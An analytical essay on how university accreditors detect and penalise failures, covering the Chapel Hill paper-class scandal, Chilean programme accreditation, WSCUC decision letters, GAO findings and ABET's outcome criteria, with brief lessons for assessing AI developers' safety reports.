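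Even with these problems, the Chilean study is better evidence of bias than a count of where US commissioners work. It also supports Cooper's objection to recusal. Commissioners could not vote on their own universities, so the whole pattern comes from votes that the rule allowed.

Under a 2018 law, groups of universities no longer choose any of Chile's commissioners. The president appoints six of the 12 with the agreement of three-fifths of the Senate, and most of the others come from lists prepared by the council that oversees senior public appointments. Servicio Civil's *Antecedentes candidato nombrado y candidatos nominados* documents one such appointment, of a business graduate to a seat for innovation. However, the academics on the commission can still have ties to universities, and Barroilhet and colleagues leave open whether the reform will reduce bias.

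A panel that assesses AI developers should publish each member's verdict on each company, the reasons for it, and who appointed the member. It could do this while keeping security details confidential. With so few frontier developers, 181 votes would take years to accumulate, so members should also record a separate judgement on each major safeguard before they discuss it. Publication would make favouritism easier to detect but might not prevent it, so members should stay out of decisions on any company with close ties to their employer or to whoever appointed them.

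## What self-studies disclose: false classes in North Carolina and graduation rates in Chile

Even an honest commission can misjudge a college if the self-study, the college's account of itself, is wrong. The self-study tells outsiders how the college is doing, and writing it should make staff find and fix weaknesses. A scandal at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill shows how little outsiders may learn from what a college tells them. A study of Chilean degree programmes offers some evidence on whether preparing for a review improves a programme.

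### Eighteen years of classes without teaching

Between 1993 and 2011, Chapel Hill's Department of African and Afro-American Studies offered classes that no professor taught. The fullest account is *Investigation of Irregular Classes in the Department of African and Afro-American Studies* (2014), by Wainstein, Jay and Kukowski, three lawyers whom the university hired. Deborah Crowder, the department's office administrator, chose the students, gave them a topic and collected a single paper from each at the end of the semester. She graded the papers, usually with an A or a high B, often after skimming the introduction and conclusion. The department's chair, Julius Nyang'oro, went along with it.

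Crowder first listed these "paper classes" as independent study, in which a student normally works alone under a professor's supervision. From the late 1990s she listed many of them as ordinary lecture courses. Over the 18 years there were 188 such lecture classes and hundreds of individual independent studies. More than 3,100 students took at least one paper class. The average grade was 3.62, compared with 3.28 in the department's regular classes. Eighty-one students reached the 2.0 average they needed to graduate only because of a paper class.

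Athletes made up just over 4 percent of undergraduates but 47 percent of the identifiable enrolments in the lecture paper classes. Their academic counsellors steered many of them into these classes to keep their grades high enough to play. Crowder retired in 2009, and that autumn the football team's average grade fell to its lowest in ten years. The counsellors had to explain to the coaches that players no longer had courses that didn't require them to attend, take notes or stay awake.

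Many people at the university knew about part of the arrangement. Some counsellors knew that Crowder did the grading, while others knew only that the classes were easy. At least three other professors in the department also knew something. In 2005 or 2006 a senior dean, Bobbi Owen, noticed that Nyang'oro was nominally supervising about 300 independent studies a year and told him to reduce the number. Owen does not remember this, but Wainstein and colleagues found strong corroboration. The number fell, but Owen did not ask how one professor could have supervised 300 students, and by then Crowder was running most paper classes as lectures. Another official warned Owen that somebody else seemed to be signing Nyang'oro's name on grade-change forms. Owen obtained a sample signature for comparison but apparently told nobody more senior.

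Wainstein and colleagues found no evidence that any chancellor knew about the classes. This finding deserves weight because they interviewed 126 people and searched 1.6 million emails and other documents, although five people refused to talk, four of them connected with football. The university was paying them, but their investigation did it too much damage to be easily dismissed as a whitewash.

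### Checks that missed one department

Chapel Hill had procedures that should have uncovered the classes. Outside experts reviewed departments with graduate programmes every five years, but this department had no graduate programme. Colleagues reviewed tenured professors every five years, but department chairs were exempt. When Nyang'oro came up for reappointment as chair in 1997, 2002 and 2007, deans interviewed the department's faculty and heard no concerns about irregular classes. The dean who monitored teaching loads was looking for professors who taught too little.

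A self-study could have described all of these procedures truthfully. Full accreditation reviews take place at least every ten years, so Chapel Hill must have gone through at least one while the classes were running. Peer reviewers who read that the university regularly reviewed its departments and professors would have had little reason to suspect that Nyang'oro had been left out of both kinds of review.

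Investigators later found suspect classes in the registrar's records by searching for courses with no room or meeting time, unusually high grades, or the word "Staff" in place of a teacher's name. A visitor could have asked about the 300 independent studies in an afternoon, but would have needed a list of courses and their instructors as well as the university's description of its policies.

### How the classes came to light

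Journalists exposed the classes in the summer of 2011. According to the university's own review, UNC-Chapel Hill (2012), a paper for a Swahili class became public as an attachment to a complaint. It listed Nyang'oro as the instructor, and the media reported that parts of it appeared to be plagiarised. In August a reporter asked about another football player, whose partial transcript had come from an unnamed source. The player had earned a B+ in an advanced bioethics class in the summer before his first year, before taking introductory writing.

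Jonathan Hartlyn, a senior dean, called Nyang'oro to a meeting. Nyang'oro could not remember teaching either student and suggested that Crowder had run the classes. A long series of inquiries followed, and the findings of the three main ones differed greatly.

| Inquiry | Earliest irregular class | Irregular classes | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two deans, May 2012 | 2007, the first year they examined | 52 | Nine classes apparently had no supervision by a professor, and 43 had little or no teaching |
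| James Martin, a former state governor, December 2012 | 1997 | 216 proven or possible | Only Crowder and Nyang'oro acted unethically in the department; athletes were no more common than in its other courses |
| Wainstein and colleagues, October 2014 | 1993 | 188 lecture classes and hundreds of independent studies | Some counsellors colluded with Crowder; athletes made up 48 percent of enrolments, compared with 8 percent in regular courses |

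Martin's total is higher than Wainstein's because it included doubtful cases, some of which proved legitimate. But Martin's findings about who was involved were too generous to the university. Crowder and Nyang'oro refused to give interviews during a criminal investigation, and the university had set Martin a deadline that left no time for a full email search. Carol Folt, who became chancellor in 2013, noticed that the email search was incomplete. She and the president of the state university system commissioned the third inquiry once the two central witnesses became available.

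### What the accreditor heard

SACSCOC, Chapel Hill's accreditor, opened a review in July 2012. Holden Thorp, then the chancellor, said in the UNC General Alumni Association's *Accreditors* that the university had sent SACSCOC every report on the scandal. SACSCOC found that the university was failing standards in four areas. The Daily Tar Heel (2013), the student newspaper, listed them as academic policies, support services, student records and the definition of a credit hour. A special committee visited in April 2013, and in June the accreditor's board decided to monitor the university for a year without sanctioning it.

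The university had to deal with credits it had already awarded. WRAL's *UNC-CH not punished for academic irregularities* reported that 46 current students had passed the classes in question. Each could submit old coursework for review, sit an exam or take another course. SACSCOC ended its monitoring in June 2014. Its president, Belle Wheelan, later told the public radio station WUNC (2014) that the university had demonstrated compliance at the time.

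Four months later, Wainstein's findings suggested that this judgement had been badly informed. In a November letter to the university, quoted at length in the UNC General Alumni Association's *Accreditors Open New Probe, Say UNC Not Diligent*, SACSCOC complained that the university "was not diligent in providing information" to the committee. It said that at least two people the committee had interviewed seemed to have had earlier knowledge or concerns that they did not mention. It also said that the new evidence refuted the university's claim that only two people were responsible for the fraud.

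The university denied withholding anything and maintained that the committee had received "the information it sought", according to the UNC General Alumni Association's *Response to Accreditors UNC Says It Didn't Withhold Information*. Both sides could be right, because a university can hand over every report while individual employees keep quiet about what they saw, and it can answer every question without volunteering information the visitors did not think to ask for. Wainstein and colleagues found no sign of a cover-up by senior leaders. They blamed inexperience, disbelief and a failure to grasp the scale of the problem.

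In June 2015, SACSCOC put Chapel Hill on probation for a year. It had raised questions about 18 standards in a letter the previous November, and the university had replied with more than 200 pages. The UNC General Alumni Association's *SACS Wants More Evidence UNC's Changes Are Working* reported that the reply satisfied the board on 11 standards. The seven that remained included integrity, programme content and control of college sports. In practice, the university had to send more documentation, according to the Associated Press' *Accrediting body*. The accreditor then asked for evidence by April 2016 that specific reforms were working, in a letter published by UNC-Chapel Hill (2015). A special committee would also meet university officials that spring.

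Probation therefore came four years after the classes had stopped, and it was based on evidence someone else had gathered. Wheelan's description of the procedure helps explain why. SACSCOC reads a report and writes to the college for proof of compliance wherever it appears noncompliant, and the board acts on the college's answer. This method works only if the college knows the truth and is willing to tell it.

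SACSCOC treats a college's failure to assess itself honestly as a breach of integrity, which can lead to a sanction. But SACSCOC's *Resource Manual for The Principles of Accreditation* notes that a college does not address the integrity principle in its compliance report. That is sensible, because a college's assurance of its own honesty would be weak evidence. The accreditor therefore has to learn about dishonesty some other way, and at Chapel Hill it learned from newspapers and from lawyers with access to the emails.

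### What is in the review files

Other accreditors also relied heavily on accounts of procedure, as Chapel Hill's did. In 2018 the Center for American Progress read the self-studies and peer team reports of 14 colleges, two for each of the seven large regional accreditors. It found that the reviews concentrated on whether a college had a process for improving itself. Having a written process was often enough for a college to succeed, even if its results were poor.

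The sample is small. Most accreditors did not require colleges to publish these files, so the think tank had to rely largely on colleges that chose to. The sample probably makes colleges look better than they are, since those with embarrassing files are presumably the least likely to post them. The New England accreditor reviewed 28 US colleges in 2016 and 2017, and only two of them published both documents. The think tank found no for-profit college with a national accreditor that had published both.

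Accreditors objected that they do look at results. They argued that federal data are often unreliable and that colleges teach such different students that a single measure would be unfair. The think tank partly agreed, since most accreditors collected graduation rates or similar figures every year. But like Ithaka S+R, it found no clear link between bad figures and consequences. Commissioners make their decisions in private, so the think tank also could not see how they reached them, and some may have been stricter than the files suggest.

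Secrecy also keeps self-studies from people who could correct them. More than 3,100 Chapel Hill students had taken a class that never met, and they knew more about those classes than the deans did. Any of them could have contradicted a self-study that described the department's teaching as normal, but only if they could read it and someone invited them to comment. Publication would not have guaranteed discovery, because students who receive an easy A have little reason to complain.

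Defenders of self-study can reply that its main value is in helping a college improve, and that the college may learn a great deal from it even if outsiders learn little. Chapel Hill adopted a version of this idea in 2012, when its College of Arts and Sciences began to review every department using a self-study, a visit by outside experts and a follow-up meeting with the dean. In autumn 2014, professors from three other universities reviewed the department at the centre of the scandal and reported "enormous progress".

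This is encouraging but weak evidence for self-study. The university cited the verdict while defending its accreditation, and the department also had a new chair, a new curriculum and statewide attention. Almost any department would have changed under that pressure. A better test is what happens when ordinary programmes prepare for a review they have chosen.

### Chilean programmes before their first review

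In a draft study, *Signaling Quality or Gaming the System*, Molina and Valdebenito (2025) examined Chilean degree programmes in the years around their first accreditation. CNA, the commission in the bribery case, accredited individual programmes as well as whole universities until a 2018 law ended the practice. It delegated many of the programme reviews to private agencies. Programmes went through the same steps as universities and could be accredited for the same lengths of time. In most fields, programme accreditation was voluntary. The study covers 1,090 programmes in those fields from 2007 to 2018, of which 782 won accreditation for the first time during the period and 308 never had it.

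The programmes that later won accreditation were already larger and attracted applicants with higher test scores, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers instead used difference-in-differences, which compares changes rather than levels. For example, if applications to a programme rose by 15 percent after accreditation while applications to unaccredited programmes rose by 5 percent over the same years, they would attribute the extra 10 percentage points to accreditation.

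The design is "staggered" because programmes won accreditation in different years. A programme accredited in 2010 is a poor comparison for one accredited in 2013, because its own accreditation may still be increasing its applications. The researchers therefore compared each programme only with those that were not yet accredited or never became so. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without accreditation. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups were moving together beforehand.

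Before accreditation, applications and enrolment followed similar trends in the accredited and comparison programmes. But the share of students who graduated on time, meaning within the official length of the degree plus one year, was already rising relative to the comparison programmes, and it levelled off after accreditation. On-time graduation is one of the results that reviewers examine. Molina and Valdebenito found no significant change, on average, in the number of places, lecturers or buildings, or in campus space per student, and they call this "window dressing".

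Graduation rose only slightly, probably by no more than a few percentage points. The draft shows the rise only in a chart, with a scale marked from −2 to 2 points. The on-time graduation rate in the comparison group averaged 21 percent. In a programme that admits about 60 students a year, two percentage points is roughly one extra student graduating on time. A department could achieve that by telephoning a few students who had nearly finished, extending their deadlines or reading their theses faster. Molina and Valdebenito suggest such tactics, but their data do not show whether any programme used them.

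The improvement may also have been real. Graduating on time saves students money, and a department that contacts students who have stalled is doing its job, whatever its motive, and doesn't need new buildings to do it. The study's measures of investment are also crude. It had building and space figures only for whole campuses and divided them among programmes by enrolment, so a new laboratory for one programme would hardly show up. At the least prestigious universities, staffing did increase slightly before accreditation.

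Molina and Valdebenito's main reply is that graduation stopped improving after accreditation, just when the programmes were attracting stronger students. This is less persuasive than it sounds, because few of those students could have affected the graduation rate during the study. They enrolled after accreditation, most would need at least four years to finish, and the study follows programmes for only four years after the decision. If the earlier improvement had come from a purely temporary push, the graduation rate should also have fallen once the reviewers left, but the study describes a levelling off.

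Programmes also chose when to apply, and some may have waited until their graduation figures looked good. In that case, the review didn't cause the rise that came before it. The pattern appeared at universities with low and middling reputations but not at the top ones. This doesn't settle the question, because weaker programmes had more reason to make their figures look good and also more room to improve.

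Programmes seeking accreditation slightly improved their graduation rates, which reviewers would check, but on average they showed no sign of broader investment. To find out whether students were better off, researchers would need to know whether programmes lowered their standards for a degree and how the extra graduates fared at work.

Applicants still responded strongly to accreditation. First-choice applications rose by 10.2 percent, or about six per programme, and enrolment rose by 7.3 percent, or four to five students. Applications rose by similar amounts among richer and poorer families. Fewer students then transferred to another university, which suggests that accreditation helped some students choose well, or at least gave them a reason to stay.

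The result was very different in medicine, dentistry and teaching, where the law made accreditation compulsory. Enrolment there fell by about 20 percent afterwards. Molina and Valdebenito suggest that applicants learned little from accreditation when every programme had to seek it, so they looked at how long it was granted for. Compulsory programmes tended to get shorter periods, which may have put applicants off. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the comparison is weaker here because no group of programmes stayed outside the system.

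### Not knowing, not telling and improving only what is measured

These cases involve three failures that need different remedies. Until 2011, the main problem at Chapel Hill was that its leaders did not know the classes were false. A stricter demand for honesty would have changed little, since the people who would have signed a self-study apparently believed the classes were normal. They needed someone to check the course records and talk to the counsellors. They were also partly to blame for their ignorance, because a dean who saw 300 independent studies under one name asked only for a smaller number and so avoided finding out what was wrong.

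University employees first kept what they knew from their superiors, and, if SACSCOC was right, some people later withheld information in interviews with its committee. Penalties for concealment and protection for staff who speak up can help prevent this, but penalties for the underlying problem encourage concealment. A department that admits a serious weakness in a self-study may trigger a sanction for the whole college, so its staff have a reason to write about minor faults instead. The self-study's two purposes therefore conflict, because people examine themselves most frankly when the reader cannot punish them. Colleges could reduce the conflict by keeping an internal review like Chapel Hill's separate from the file that goes to the accreditor, as long as the accreditor can still inspect the underlying records.

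A college can improve only what is measured even when everybody is honest and well informed. The Chilean programmes, for example, may have reported their graduation rates accurately. An accreditor can guard against this by checking the same figures again a few years after the review and by checking some results that the college did not know would be checked.

The greatest weakness of an AI developer's safety report is what the developer doesn't know. Chapel Hill's deans could have discovered the false classes by reading a class list or opening a classroom door, but a developer often has no equally simple way to find out how a model will behave outside its tests, so even an honest report can be wrong. Developers make this problem worse when they improve only what the tests measure, because a model trained on material similar to a test may pass it and still be dangerous in other situations.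 Outside assessors therefore need raw test results, interviews with staff below management, and tests that the developer has not seen.

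## What leads to a sanction: a California accreditor's decision letters

Once a commission has the self-study and the peer team's report, its members decide which of a college's faults deserve a penalty. All accreditors publish notices of their decisions, but only WSCUC, the accreditor that began in California, keeps a full public archive of the letters that explain them. *What Commission Action Letters Reveal* (Childress, Pisacreta and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the archive for Ithaka S+R, found that WSCUC's penalties mostly concerned money and management, and that it brought up student results more often with colleges it was approving.

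### How the researchers sorted the letters

Each letter gives WSCUC's decision and lists what the college must improve, with references to numbered criteria in the accreditor's handbook. Even colleges in good standing usually receive such a list. In 2019, for example, WSCUC renewed the accreditation of California State University, Los Angeles for ten years, the maximum. It praised the university's progress on graduation rates but said more work was needed under the criterion on graduation and retention.

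The researchers classified each letter by the most serious action in it. A letter that renewed or continued accreditation was positive if it contained nothing worse. A letter with a notice of concern or a sanction was negative, even if it also renewed accreditation, as WSCUC's 2014 letter to the Academy of Art University did. A letter that reduced a college's sanction from probation to a warning was also negative. Letters that only deferred a decision were neutral.

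The researchers collected 491 letters to 200 institutions and analysed 438 of them. They left out WSCUC's letters from before 2014 because those cite its 2008 handbook, whose criteria do not match those of the 2013 edition. Of the 438 letters, 359 were positive and 68 were negative (37 notices of concern and 31 sanctions).

Childress and colleagues assigned each of the 2013 handbook's 41 criteria to one of eight themes. The four themes below show the contrast most clearly.

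| Theme | Criteria in the theme | Positive letters that cite it | Negative letters that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial responsibility | 2 | 62% | 88% |
| Student outcomes and success | 3 | 60% | 42% |
| Academic quality | 11 | 81% | 61% |
| Planning and continuous improvement | 7 | 82% | 65% |

Finance has only two criteria, so its lead in the negative letters does not come from having more rules to break. The percentages imply that about 21 percent of the letters citing finance were negative, compared with 6 percent of those that did not cite it. For student outcomes the relationship ran the other way, at 12 percent and 21 percent. (These figures leave out the neutral letters.)

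WSCUC cited finance in roughly 90 percent of notices of concern and a similar share of sanctions. It cited student outcomes less often in sanctions than in notices, and governance more often. WSCUC ordered a follow-up visit in 104 of the positive letters, and 71 percent of these cited finance, compared with about 58 percent of the other positive letters. Student outcomes made little difference to whether it ordered a visit.

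### Reasons for caution about the letters

WSCUC cited results in 42 percent of the negative letters, so it did not ignore them. The gap between 42 and 60 percent may make it look more indifferent to results than it was. A regular review covers the whole college, while a letter after a special visit may deal only with the problems that prompted the visit. If more of the negative letters followed special visits, they would cite fewer standards of most kinds.

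The type of college also affects the comparison. Public colleges received only one of the negative letters, and 70 percent of all letters to public colleges cited student outcomes. These letters therefore raise the share of positive letters that cite student outcomes but hardly affect the share of negative ones. Comparing positive and negative letters to private colleges alone would be fairer, but the study does not do so.

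The finance theme also includes risk management and technology. A theme cited in a letter may not have caused the sanction. If a letter cites finance, governance and graduation rates together, a reader cannot tell which of them led the commissioners to impose it.

The study covers only one accreditor, which is unusually open. WSCUC posts letters only for colleges that are currently accredited or are candidates for accreditation, so the archive omits colleges that have lost accreditation, the heaviest penalty. Including their letters might make finance look even more important, as it was when Bay State College lost its accreditation in New England. Childress and colleagues also did not link the letters to later results, so the study cannot show whether citing a college for its graduation rate helps to raise it.

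### Which colleges accreditors penalised nationally

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined whether colleges with weak results or weak finances were more likely to receive a penalty, rather than starting with the accreditors' reasons. Its report, *Higher Education* (2014), used federal records from October 2009 to March 2014. In that time accreditors terminated the accreditation of 66 colleges and put 328 on probation.

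GAO combined several measures, including graduation, dropout, retention and loan default rates, into one indicator of student outcomes. It built a similar indicator of financial health for private colleges. It then estimated the chance of termination or probation for the weakest and strongest quarters of colleges on each indicator. At the time, regional accreditors, including WSCUC, mainly covered public and nonprofit colleges, while national accreditors mainly covered for-profit ones.

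| Colleges | Weakest outcomes | Strongest outcomes | Weakest finances | Strongest finances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, regional accreditor | 4.4% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Public, regional accreditor | 3.9% | 0.7% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Private, national accreditor | 7.7% | 6.2% | 20.8% | 0.0% |

GAO's main conclusion was that accreditors as a whole were no more likely to penalise colleges with weak outcomes, but regional and national accreditors differed widely. Regional accreditors did penalise colleges with weak outcomes more often, while the gap for national accreditors was not statistically significant. Under a regional accreditor, a college at the 5th percentile for graduation rates had a 7.9 percent chance of termination or probation, compared with 0.2 percent for a college at the 95th. Both groups were much harder on colleges with weak finances.

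However, even here the regional accreditors may have been responding to colleges' finances. A college that loses many students also loses their tuition fees, so weak outcomes and weak finances often go together. GAO estimated the two effects jointly for private colleges under all types of accreditor. A one-point increase on its financial risk scale was associated with a 0.55 percentage point increase in the chance of a penalty. The estimate for academic risk was slightly negative and not statistically distinguishable from zero. GAO did not publish this joint estimate for regional accreditors alone.

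Surprisingly, the national accreditors did worse on outcomes even though they often set numerical targets, while regional accreditors usually let colleges choose their own goals. One national accreditor required each programme's graduation and job-placement rates to be no more than one standard deviation below the average for comparable programmes. One explanation is that national accreditors relied on job-placement rates, which the federal data did not include and which colleges such as Corinthian could falsify. Another is that some accreditors did not necessarily penalise a college for missing a target. In either case, a numerical standard achieves little unless somebody checks the number and failure has consequences.

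GAO also read the letters for 127 terminations and probations from fiscal year 2012. Accreditors cited finance in 75 of them and academic quality in 61. Regional accreditors, though, cited academic quality slightly more often than finance, 14 times to 12. This differs from the later WSCUC letters, but the numbers are small, and GAO's academic quality category was wider, covering the curriculum as well as student results. WSCUC may also differ from other regional accreditors.

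### The count of "under 3 percent"

Critics of accreditation often quote a more dramatic figure from Stig Leschly and Yazmin Guzman of the organisation College101, who classified the actions that accreditors took from 2012 to 2021. They found that under 3 percent of these actions penalised a college for poor student outcomes or low-quality programmes.

Sources differ on the total number of actions. Kissel and Rosenberger (2023), in *The Politicization of Higher Education Accreditation*, cite page 5 of the report for 31,699 actions, 2.7 percent of which were penalties of this kind. Cooper, in *Accreditors rarely enforce student outcomes standards at colleges*, also puts the total at nearly 32,000, but the summary of College101's *Report on Oversight of College Academic Quality by Higher Education Accreditors* gives roughly 40,000. The percentage was probably calculated from the lower figure,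 since Kissel and Rosenberger give the two together. The higher figure may include actions that the final analysis left out.

The percentage is less damning than it appears because most accreditor actions are routine approvals. In CHEA's figures for 2023, accreditors granted or renewed accreditation in 88 percent of their actions. Denials, withdrawals, warnings, probations and show-cause orders made up about 10 percent that year and 18 percent in 2018. If College101's data had a similar mix, penalties over outcomes or programme quality would make up between 15 and 28 percent of all penalties. This estimate is rough because the two datasets cover different years and may count actions differently.

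The underlying records are also imperfect because accreditors used different terms for similar actions. After a January 2016 memorandum, the U.S. Department of Education wrote to accreditors to clarify what they should report, but by then the period that Leschly and Guzman studied was almost half over.

Of 1,146 colleges with graduation rates below 40 percent, accreditors penalised only 83, or 7 percent, over quality in the ten years. This finding, from the same report, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the total. Cooper, who discloses past paid work for College101, adds that the colleges penalised over outcomes were mostly small schools that award certificates, especially beauty schools, and rarely large universities.

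College101 singles out the regional accreditors as especially lenient, with only 1 percent of their actions concerning quality. GAO, however, found that regional accreditors were the ones whose penalties fell on colleges with weak outcomes. GAO looked at which colleges were penalised, whatever the reason, while College101 looked at the reasons. Both findings would hold if regional accreditors often cited finances or management when they penalised colleges with poor results.

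### Why the government cannot set a minimum

Student achievement is one of ten areas in which the Higher Education Act requires accreditors to have standards. The law lets achievement standards vary with a college's mission, and lets a college set its own. It lists course completion, licensing exams and job placement as results to consider where appropriate.

The Act then forbids the Education Department to issue regulations on the content of an accreditor's standards in any area. On student achievement, it further bars the Secretary from setting any criterion that "specifies, defines, or prescribes" the standards that accreditors use. In Rounds's example, the Secretary could not make accreditors require colleges to graduate at least 50 percent of their students. An accreditor may still choose such a minimum for itself.

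Before recognising an accreditor, the department must find that the accreditor's standards are effective at ensuring quality. In 2014 GAO recommended that the department examine whether existing standards worked and, if necessary, ask Congress for more power. The department agreed only in part, replying that the law contained no measure of effectiveness except whether colleges met their own stated objectives.

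The general ban covers financial standards too, but the department itself scores private colleges on three financial ratios. It can require a college with a weak score to post a letter of credit, which guarantees the department money if the college closes. In 2014 it had no comparable routine check on graduation or retention. An accreditor could therefore cite audited accounts and a federal score when questioning a college's finances, but it had no official threshold for judging a graduation rate too low.

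This difference makes the GAO results harder to interpret. GAO's financial indicator included the department's restrictions on colleges, and one national accreditor told GAO it kept a watch list of schools the department had identified as financially weak. Some of the link between poor finances and penalties may therefore exist because accreditors followed the department rather than finding problems themselves.

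Only Congress can lift the ban. Childress and Pisacreta suggest an amendment that would let the department set minimum results or name trends that should lead to closer scrutiny, such as persistently low retention of first-year students.

### The argument over process and outcomes

Critics believe that accreditors should judge colleges mainly by what happens to their students. The Center for American Progress (2018) recommended that accreditors collect the same outcome data, attach clear benchmarks to their standards and state in advance what would happen to a college that fell short. Kissel and Rosenberger, writing for the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complain that accreditors use their authority in disputes over who runs a university while more than 100 colleges graduate under 20 percent of their students within four years. In December 2012, for example, SACSCOC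 put the University of Virginia on warning after its trustees tried to remove its president.

Accreditors have several good replies. One is that colleges teach very different students. A community college that enrols working parents will usually graduate fewer of its students than a selective university, even if it teaches them better. The federal graduation rate that GAO used also covered only first-time, full-time students, so it missed many community college students. A fixed minimum could encourage colleges to turn away applicants who might fail, or to pass students who should fail.

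Colleges also have different purposes, and the same accreditor may oversee a small vocational school and a research university. Accreditors told GAO that they knew the circumstances behind a college's figures and sometimes preferred to help it improve. The WSCUC letters are consistent with this, since in 60 percent of the positive ones WSCUC asked the college to work on student outcomes.

The best argument for putting finance first is that insolvency harms every student at once. A college that runs out of money mid-semester may graduate none of its students, while even one with a poor graduation rate graduates some. Financial figures are also available sooner. Graduation rates for bachelor's degrees count students who finish within six years, so the 2012 rate describes students who enrolled in about 2006, while last year's accounts can show that a college may close next year.

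These replies justify caution with outcome standards, but not having no minimum. Accreditors can adjust for differences in admissions. When GAO adjusted for students' income, race, age and part-time status, the relationship between each outcome and the chance of a penalty did not change. Colleges with different missions need different minimums, and an accreditor could compare a community college with similar ones. The danger of insolvency is a reason to put finance first, but an accreditor can act on finance and results in the same review. That danger also does little to explain a warning over the removal of a president, although a badly run board can eventually damage a college.

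Process standards are useful because a college can change its procedures more quickly than its graduation rate, and a reviewer can tell it exactly what to change. But procedures are only valuable if they improve results, and an accreditor cannot know whether they do unless it compares the two.

Veterans Education Success offers a less charitable explanation, that colleges have captured their accreditors and do not want to be judged on results. A captured accreditor could still be strict about finance, because few of its members are close to bankruptcy and a sudden closure embarrasses the rest. A minimum graduation rate could threaten many members at once, so colleges have more reason to resist it. Either capture or the difficulty of measuring quality would produce the pattern in the letters, and neither the GAO report nor the College101 count can distinguish between them.

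For AI developers, the equivalent of finance would be the standards that an assessor can check from records: whether a company published its safety framework, ran the promised tests before release, and controlled access to the files that make up its models. Some of these standards matter a great deal, since the theft of a dangerous model could do harm as suddenly as a bankruptcy. But they would probably lead to most of the sanctions, while the harder question of whether safeguards work would lead only to recommendations. Assessors should therefore agree in advance which measured results, such as a high rate of safeguard failures under attack, are bad enough to bring a sanction even when the paperwork is in order.

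## Two attempts to judge results: engineering degrees and public data dashboards

US accreditors have made two large attempts to give student results more weight. In the 1990s ABET, which accredits engineering programmes, replaced detailed rules about courses with a list of abilities graduates should have. Between 2010 and 2024 the seven large accreditors that used to divide the country by region adopted data dashboards, which chart a college's graduation rate and other figures, and similar tools. Engineering programmes appear to have changed more than colleges did, but the two evaluations measured such different things that the comparison is shaky.

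### Engineering Criteria 2000

For most of the second half of the twentieth century, ABET's standards specified what an engineering programme taught, who taught it and in what facilities. ABET (2015) later described these standards as rigid and prescriptive. By the 1980s, employers were complaining that new engineers had good technical knowledge but communicated badly and worked poorly in teams. According to *The Changing Face of Engineering Education* (Lattuca, Terenzini and colleagues, 2006), deans blamed the accreditation rules for stopping them from fixing this, and some suggested finding a different accreditor.

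ABET's board approved new standards, called Engineering Criteria 2000 (EC2000), in 1996. They listed 11 learning outcomes. Some were technical, such as applying mathematics and science, and others concerned teamwork, ethics or "an ability to communicate effectively" (quoted in Peterson, 2024, *A longitudial study of the ABET outcomes based accreditation model*). Each programme had to publish goals for its students' learning, measure whether they reached them and use the findings to improve. Programmes due for review between 1998 and 2000 could choose the old or new criteria, and the new ones became compulsory in 2001.

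EC2000 was only partly an outcome standard. ABET named the abilities but set no common test or pass mark, and each programme measured its own students. In practice, a programme had to show that it had a working system for measurement and improvement, which is a process standard. ABET still went further than WSCUC, which lets each college choose its own learning outcomes.

### What graduates and employers reported

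In 2002 ABET commissioned researchers at Pennsylvania State University to find out whether the new criteria had worked. For *Engineering Change* (2006), Lattuca, Terenzini and Volkwein studied 203 programmes at 40 institutions. They received responses from 5,494 graduates from 1994 (a 42 percent response rate), 4,330 graduates from 2004 (34 percent), 1,243 faculty members, 147 programme chairs and 1,622 employers.

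At least three-quarters of the chairs reported more emphasis on communication, teamwork and engineering design. Half to two-thirds of the faculty reported using more group work, design projects and similar methods. However, the survey asked faculty to compare a course with the first time they had taught it. Teachers often change a course as they gain experience, and some may have first taught theirs after 1996.

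The graduates rated their own abilities at the time of graduation, from 1 (no ability) to 5 (high ability). After the researchers adjusted for students' backgrounds and institution type, the 2004 graduates rated themselves higher on all nine scales. These five scales include the largest and smallest differences.

| Ability | 1994 graduates | 2004 graduates | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
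| Understanding societal and global issues | 2.95 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| Working in groups | 3.83 | 4.22 | 0.47 |
| Applying engineering skills | 3.56 | 3.95 | 0.47 |
| Ethics and professionalism | 3.66 | 4.04 | 0.46 |
| Applying mathematics and science | 4.02 | 4.07 | 0.07 |

A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings are spread. A difference of 0.80 standard deviations means that the average 2004 graduate gave a higher rating than about 79 percent of the 1994 graduates. The average difference across the nine scales was 0.36, which social scientists usually call moderate. Some faculty had feared that teaching teamwork and ethics would crowd out mathematics and science, but the ratings show no sign of that.

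Nobody tested the graduates, so it is too generous to call this the first large study to show clearly that effective assessment improves learning, as the minutes of an assessment committee at Indiana University do. The researchers had planned to compare scores on the Fundamentals of Engineering examination from 1996 and 2004 but could not get permission to use them. They defend self-ratings by citing earlier research in which such ratings correlated with test scores at about 0.5 to 0.7. Those correlations show that people who rate themselves highly tend to score well, but not that two groups surveyed at different stages of their careers use the scale in the same way.

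The 2004 group answered as they were finishing their degrees, while the 1994 group had to remember how able they had been ten years earlier. After a decade of work, an engineer may realise how little a new graduate understands about working in a team or about a project's effects on society, but their view of their college mathematics might change less. This could produce the pattern in the table even if the two groups had left college equally capable.

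Employers' answers are a partial check on what graduates reported. Employers reported modest improvements in teamwork and communication, no change in mathematics and science, and a slight decline in problem-solving. They also thought graduates' grasp of the organisational, cultural and environmental context of their work had declined somewhat, and barely half rated it adequate. Graduates reported their largest gain in a similar area. The two questions were not identical, and employers were relying on memory, but the conflict is a good reason to doubt the 0.80 figure.

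### The programmes that postponed the new criteria

A before-and-after comparison also needs a group that the change did not affect, to show what would have happened anyway. Engineering had almost no such group, because ABET accredited 96 percent of US engineering programmes. The nearest substitute was the 48 programmes in the sample that had chosen the old criteria in 1998–2000 and so postponed their first EC2000 review for six years.

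Volkwein, Lattuca and colleagues (2007) compared these programmes with the rest in *Measuring the Impact of Professional Accreditation on Student Experiences and Learning Outcomes*. They expected the 48 postponing programmes to have changed less. Among 1994 graduates, the postponing programmes were significantly behind on eight of 17 measures of students' experiences and abilities, but among 2004 graduates they were behind on only two and ahead on two others.

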